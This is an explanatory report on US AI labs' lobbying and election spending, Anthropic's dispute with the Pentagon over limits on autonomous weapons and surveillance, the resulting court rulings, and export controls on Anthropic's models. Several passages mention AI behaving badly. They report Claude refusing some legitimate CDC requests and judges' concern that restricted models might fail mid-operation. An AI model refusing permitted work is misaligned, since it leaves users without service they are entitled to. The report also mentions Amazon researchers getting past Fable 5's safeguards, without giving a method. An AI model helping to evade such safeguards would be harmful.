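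Anthropic's lobbying spending grew more than fivefold in five quarters, while OpenAI's roughly doubled. Both amounts are still small by Washington standards. Lockheed Martin, the top spender among defense contractors, reported $4.18 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists that quarter, and Meta for 86.

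Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to only $4.4 million. POGO probably counts some filings that the other sources leave out, so its total shows the direction of spending but isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

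The totals also cover different subjects. Meta lobbied on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, and Microsoft on taxes and trade. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's total may therefore overstate its spending on AI policy, while Anthropic probably devotes nearly all of its lobbying to AI.

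### Two networks of Super PACs

The labs and their leaders put far more money into the 2026 midterm elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money went to two rival networks.

Leading the Future, a political network that supports candidates from both parties who favor light regulation, launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). The network wants federal preemption, meaning a single national framework for AI that would override state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

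The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. In the autumn of 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. It includes three Super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. That $40 million is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

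The two labs' arrangements differ in who gave the money and how the recipients could use it. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity", as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes. Anthropic gave company money but said in its July announcement (Anthropic, 2026) that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

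A restricted donation can still help a group's election work if it covers costs that other donors would otherwise pay. A candidate facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising may not care whether the money came from OpenAI or from its president, Greg Brockman. The distinction between company and personal money matters more for judging what a company has decided, because Brockman's donation doesn't show that OpenAI's board shared his aims.

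Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. Like many published totals, that figure combines donations from companies, executives and investors, some of whom funded opposing sides.

Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its network had reported $50.8 million by the end of 2025, and its main Super PAC raised $25 million in the next quarter, for a total of about $76 million. The rest may have been pledges, or money held by affiliates that don't report their donors to the election authorities.

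### What the money achieved in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They lost most of the contests that attracted attention.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

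After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and suggested that public anger about data centers and jobs had made AI money a liability. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

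Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was not much better. Most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, though Republicans may have had a bad year. Bores had also lost, despite Public First's $15 million in support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

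A network's win rate is a poor measure of its influence because the network can choose easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency Super PAC whose approach the AI networks copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, which fits Chamon and Kaplan's model, in which donors gain influence through threats they never carry out. Visible defeats make the threat less frightening, although Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left after the election.

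### Gifts, appointments and seats at the table

Donating to the president's own projects may create a closer tie than spending on congressional races. Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Microsoft also contributed. The list of donors to the new White House ballroom that the administration released that October included all three companies, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

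Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, his largest direct political contribution, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. A week before the ceremony, Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump Super PAC. Altman later gave the legal maximum to several Republicans in Congress, including Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not vote to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's 2025 budget bill.

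Musk's tie to Trump is the most direct and the least stable. He spent heavily on the 2024 election and then led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort. In June 2025 they fell out in public, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. They later reconciled.

Other people from the industry have taken government roles. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned senior executives from OpenAI and Meta as part-time officers to advise it on technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined a White House advisory council on AI in 2026, alongside Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Issue One says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety that July.

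Attendance at White House events is a weaker sign of a company's standing. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted a lunch for technology leaders. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) describes a seating chart that placed Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Zuckerberg, Pichai, Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also came, as did Amodei, although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to one chief executive who was there, Amodei raised safety concerns.

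OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord that day. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". A company may be invited to take part because it has friends in the White House, or just because the president can't credibly announce an agreement on AI without it.

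### State laws and the companies' reasons

The labs disagree most clearly on whether states should regulate AI. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft are seeking broad federal preemption of state AI laws, according to the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Meta also set up its own Super PACs in 2025 to influence state elections.

Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Sacks accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", 404 Media reported. The administration's broader position is that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said on the day of the lunch.

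OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois in spring 2026. Munis reports that OpenAI's preferred bill would have protected frontier developers from liability even if their AI caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's would have required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Anthropic says its strategy is a response to the technology. In its February announcement, it cited the dangers that people will misuse AI and that powerful systems will escape their users' control (Anthropic, 2026). It attributed the second donation to increasingly powerful models, including its own Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. It said the money was one way of "trying to raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", according to Axios (2026).

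The other companies' reasons are partly commercial and partly about who should be responsible for safety. Zuckerberg has played down fears of runaway AI and argues that each company should ensure its own products are safe. Altman and Musk are harder to classify because both called in September 2026 for giving safety measures time to catch up. Musk also supported a California safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. Musk's seat beside Trump suggests that speaking up for safety does not by itself lose an executive Trump's favor.

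The table sets out the main differences. A blank cell means that no such spending is described above.

| Lab | Lobbying, Q2 2026 | Company's election-related money | Executives' own political money | Ties to the administration | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Says it is staying out of the midterms | Brockmans: major donors to Leading the Future; Altman: $1 million to the inauguration | Brockman at the 2026 lunch; an executive in the Army Reserve | Seeks preemption; supported liability limits in Illinois |
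| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $40 million to Public First Action, not for use on candidates | Amodei: $1 million to Public First | Amodei at the lunch | Opposed the ban on state laws; supported SB 53 |
| Google | $5.3 million (Alphabet) | | | Gave to the inauguration and ballroom; Pichai at the lunch | Seeks preemption |
| Meta | $5.99 million | Own Super PACs for state elections | | Gave to the inauguration and ballroom; Zuckerberg on a White House council | Seeks preemption |
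| xAI | $190,000 (X only) | | Musk: about $288 million in 2024 | Musk led DOGE and sat beside Trump at the lunch | Musk supported a California safety bill in 2024 |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | | | Gave to the inauguration and ballroom; Nadella at the lunch | Seeks preemption |

### Why spending is a poor measure of standing

Anthropic spent $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 60 percent more than OpenAI, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic that same year. Lobbying spending can therefore be a misleading measure of a company's political connections.

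Companies lobby more when they are in trouble, as Steel found for firms under SEC investigation, and this explains part of the growth in spending. Anthropic's list of subjects shows that it lobbied about the dispute itself. But the dispute cannot explain all of the growth, because Anthropic was already spending $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. OpenAI's spending was also rising, without a comparable dispute.

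The comparison also doesn't show that Anthropic's lobbying failed, since the company might have been treated worse without it. The sums are also tiny for companies that Campaign Legal Center says are each worth close to $1 trillion, so a difference of about a million dollars is weak evidence of how hard either one is trying.

xAI is an even more extreme case. X, the social network that Musk merged into xAI, reported only $190,000 in lobbying for the second quarter of 2026, about a tenth of Anthropic's total. This leaves out any lobbying by SpaceX, but Musk's access plainly depends on other things. His election spending looks like a better predictor, except that it did not stop Trump from threatening his contracts seven months after the election.

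A fair test of whether disfavored labs get punished needs signs of a lab's standing from before the government acted. Judging standing by how officials treat a lab would make the argument circular, because any lab the government punished would count as out of favor. In the Pentagon dispute, two earlier signs are available. Altman had donated to the inauguration a year earlier, and Anthropic had opposed the administration over state AI laws in 2025. Both gave reason to expect that OpenAI would fare better, so comparing these two labs can't show whether the personal tie or the policy disagreement mattered more.

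## What happened when one lab kept its limits on military use?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from defense work. Anthropic kept both limits and lost the Pentagon's business. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. The dispute is the clearest case so far of a safety commitment blocking something a powerful customer wanted.

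### Two limits and a deadline

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

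Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

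In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do. For example, an agency that may lawfully buy phone location records can have its analysts use them to follow a few people, but with an AI model it could follow millions, and a promise to obey the law would not have prevented that.

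On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated politely in private but also argued their cases in public. Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24, called the company's concerns "understandable" and demanded that it accept the language by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on military use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while the second implies that the Pentagon needs it.

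Amodei, who had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

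Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI and seven other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI described three red lines: the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two cover the same uses as Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI said it had obtained everything Anthropic wanted and more.

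It is less clear how much these red lines restrict the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. If OpenAI's contract includes it, the red lines may prohibit only what the law already prohibits. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

Duffy considers some of OpenAI's safeguards significant but notes that the company's only remedy if the government breaks the terms is to end the contract. Anthropic had assumed that it could walk away too. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI would have good reason to hesitate before ending its own contract.

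The OpenAI deal suggests that the Pentagon could accept limits on these two uses in some form, so the limits alone may not explain how harshly the administration treated Anthropic. In his memo, Amodei attributed this treatment to Anthropic's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation, as well as to the limits. But if OpenAI's limits add nothing to the law, then OpenAI accepted a demand that Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon had a non-political reason to prefer OpenAI.

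The companies' legal structures may also have influenced their answers. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that OpenAI can present a defense contract as income for its charitable parent. A trust that exists to protect Anthropic's safety mission can appoint most of the company's board, so such a contract is harder for Anthropic to justify.

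On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection. Google had earlier dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon said the military would put the companies' AI to "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It did not say what it would pay, and some of the companies were still finalizing terms.

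Michael said the Pentagon had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With more suppliers, it has less reason to accept any one company's conditions. But the eight companies give it fewer than eight real choices, because Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia are better known for computing infrastructure than for frontier models.

The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. In April, after White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, Trump said the company was "shaping up". A model that few others can match evidently gives a lab some protection even when officials dislike its politics.

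### The government's case

The government argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may refuse. Suppose a commander relies on Claude to track incoming missiles and wants it to choose which ones to shoot down, because people are too slow. If the contract might prohibit this, the commander has to ask a company for permission or risk a dispute in the middle of an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception.

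The argument is also about who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But the institute, which filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, says a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

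The military depended on Anthropic's tools. Duffy writes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of those tools hours after the February 27 announcements. A defense official had earlier told Axios that removing them would be "an enormous pain".

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. But that reason does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator should stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not use Claude for payroll. To justify such broad measures, the government needed to show that Anthropic itself was dangerous.

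Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the government abandoned that claim in court. Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model that the tests would miss. That is a reasonable worry about any AI system. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models, which left only its claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

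### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them through the supplier's products. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also allows exclusions but sends any challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

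According to Duffy, Congress designed both laws for threats from foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese company Huawei and the Russian company Kaspersky. The government had never publicly used the 2010 law against any company, and it had publicly used the 2018 law only once, against Acronis, a Swiss firm with Russian ties.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case under the 2010 law. In March, Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

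Anthropic's most important claim was that the government had punished it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, but the government could still win by showing that it would have taken them anyway. Lin found strong evidence of this motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason for the higher risk.

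The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it security clearances, and no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin took the continued talks as a sign that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and then quietly reach a deal.

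Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before imposing the measures, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. The 2010 law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

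Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in the majority opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

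The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. This only partly conflicts with Lin's reasoning, because Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly during the negotiations, which is different from punishing it for its views on regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

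The two courts seem to have weighed similar incidents very differently. The record before Lin showed that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin thought these incidents showed no intention to interfere. The Washington majority focused on the risk that a model with built-in restrictions would fail when the military needed it, whatever the company intended.

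Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026). Her dissent was based on the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought did not cover Anthropic. The summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she thought it did, but a "not" seems to be missing, because that view would have been a reason to join the majority.

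The appointing president's party explains at most some of the judges' disagreement. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
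| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Effect | Designation blocked, along with the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business | Claude excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The San Francisco ruling may not be final either, since the government was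 expected to appeal (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling protected its business with other agencies and with defense contractors' civilian operations.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Losing the contract did little financial damage. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was at most about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by 12) that Anthropic announced in February 2026. The Pentagon canceled the contract with about 16 months remaining, so if it had planned to spend the money evenly, Anthropic lost at most about $133 million.

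The possible loss of other customers was much more serious. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It put the total loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract and about 14 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February.

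Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a high estimate, and the estimate assumed that all the measures would stay in force. Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors after less than a month. If a contractor spends $10 million a year on Claude, including $2 million for Pentagon projects, Anthropic would lose all $10 million under Hegseth's ban. Under the designation that the Washington court upheld, Anthropic would be certain to lose only the $2 million, although the contractor might drop Claude entirely to avoid running two AI systems.

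Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, but the company has not published figures that would let outsiders check this. The losses documented in the San Francisco case are much smaller. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed to news reports in April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave them little weight because the court had already blocked the measures by then.

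The actual cost is probably between $100 million and the billions that Anthropic claims. Most of the uncertainty is about customers who left, or never signed up, because they feared trouble with the government.

A lab of Anthropic's size can afford to lose a Pentagon contract to keep a safety commitment, but losing every customer that also sells to the military would be much harder. Canceling the contract ended the Pentagon's own purchases, while the ban on contractors was a penalty, like the one that Straub's results suggest for Paraguay. Lin thought the ban was probably meant as a message to other AI companies and defense contractors. If so, it could affect safety commitments most at labs that never had a public dispute with the Pentagon, because they may drop a limit, or never propose one, to avoid the same treatment.

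## Has enforcement against AI labs followed their politics?

The federal government has forced a lab to take its models off the market only once, when it ordered Anthropic to do so less than four months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. OpenAI and xAI, which had better relations with the White House, received requests or questions, or faced no visible penalty, when their models caused concern. These differences suggest favoritism, though Anthropic also went unpunished for some incidents, and OpenAI had to accept limits on a new model within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. There are only seven cases to compare, and the labs differed in their conduct as well as their politics.

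### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work.

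A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order inviting labs to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either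 model.

The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone that night. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick to say that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

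On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious new ways to get past its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

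Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back. His letter allows Commerce to require a license again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. He set no criteria for that decision and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to abandon its commitments, but only as long as Commerce wants to enforce them.

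### The official reasons

Officials said the models were dangerous and Anthropic had responded badly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of brushing off the government's concerns. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

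A source close to Anthropic disputed this account, telling Fox Business that officials gave no details on the first call, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Some of the distrust predated Fable 5. That spring, the government had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes the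 controls to suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5.

Fear of Chinese access would explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. A method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners.

Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, and said the law does not require review for this kind of letter. The studies from Ecuador and the Czech Republic found that political ties matter most where officials have a free choice. Officials have an unusually free choice over a letter like this, because it is private and no other department has to approve it.

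The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter to the government. They were more independent than Anthropic, though their profession had also lost a useful tool.

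Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, argued that a policy based on national security would have applied to every company, and that Commerce had instead used export controls selectively against "a disfavored firm".

Even if a bypass gives access only to what weaker models can already do, it shows that the safeguards can fail. Officials may have feared that the next person to get past Fable 5's safeguards would reach abilities GPT-5.5 did not have. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that the method was narrow and gave access to nothing dangerous. The government overreacted if Anthropic is right, but if Fox Business is right, the comparison with weaker models is irrelevant.

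The government has not published tests that would settle this. The US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the NSA had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but had one important gap.

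Checking whether officials treat labs equally may become harder. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. In a June 2026 letter published by Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, two House Democrats and two House Republicans had asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

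### OpenAI's next model

A better comparison for Fable 5 is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a model of similar strength that was almost ready for release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Federal regulators considered it about as capable as Anthropic's restricted models, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026), which does not name a source for the claim. OpenAI agreed to the request, though Altman told his staff that having the government approve customers one by one was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

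Altman had donated to Trump's inauguration and sat beside him at the G7 summit eight days before that report. His connections did not exempt OpenAI from restrictions, so favoritism alone cannot explain which models the government held back.

OpenAI did get gentler treatment. It received a request instead of an order backed by criminal penalties, and it held daily technical talks with officials before its launch. Anthropic had 90 minutes, three days after its own launch. The timing accounts for part of this difference, because a company cannot recall a product it has not released. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a lab that argued. Kessler later said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

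In September, the White House treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. It asked both to hold their models back from British testers while it took steps to make sure US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
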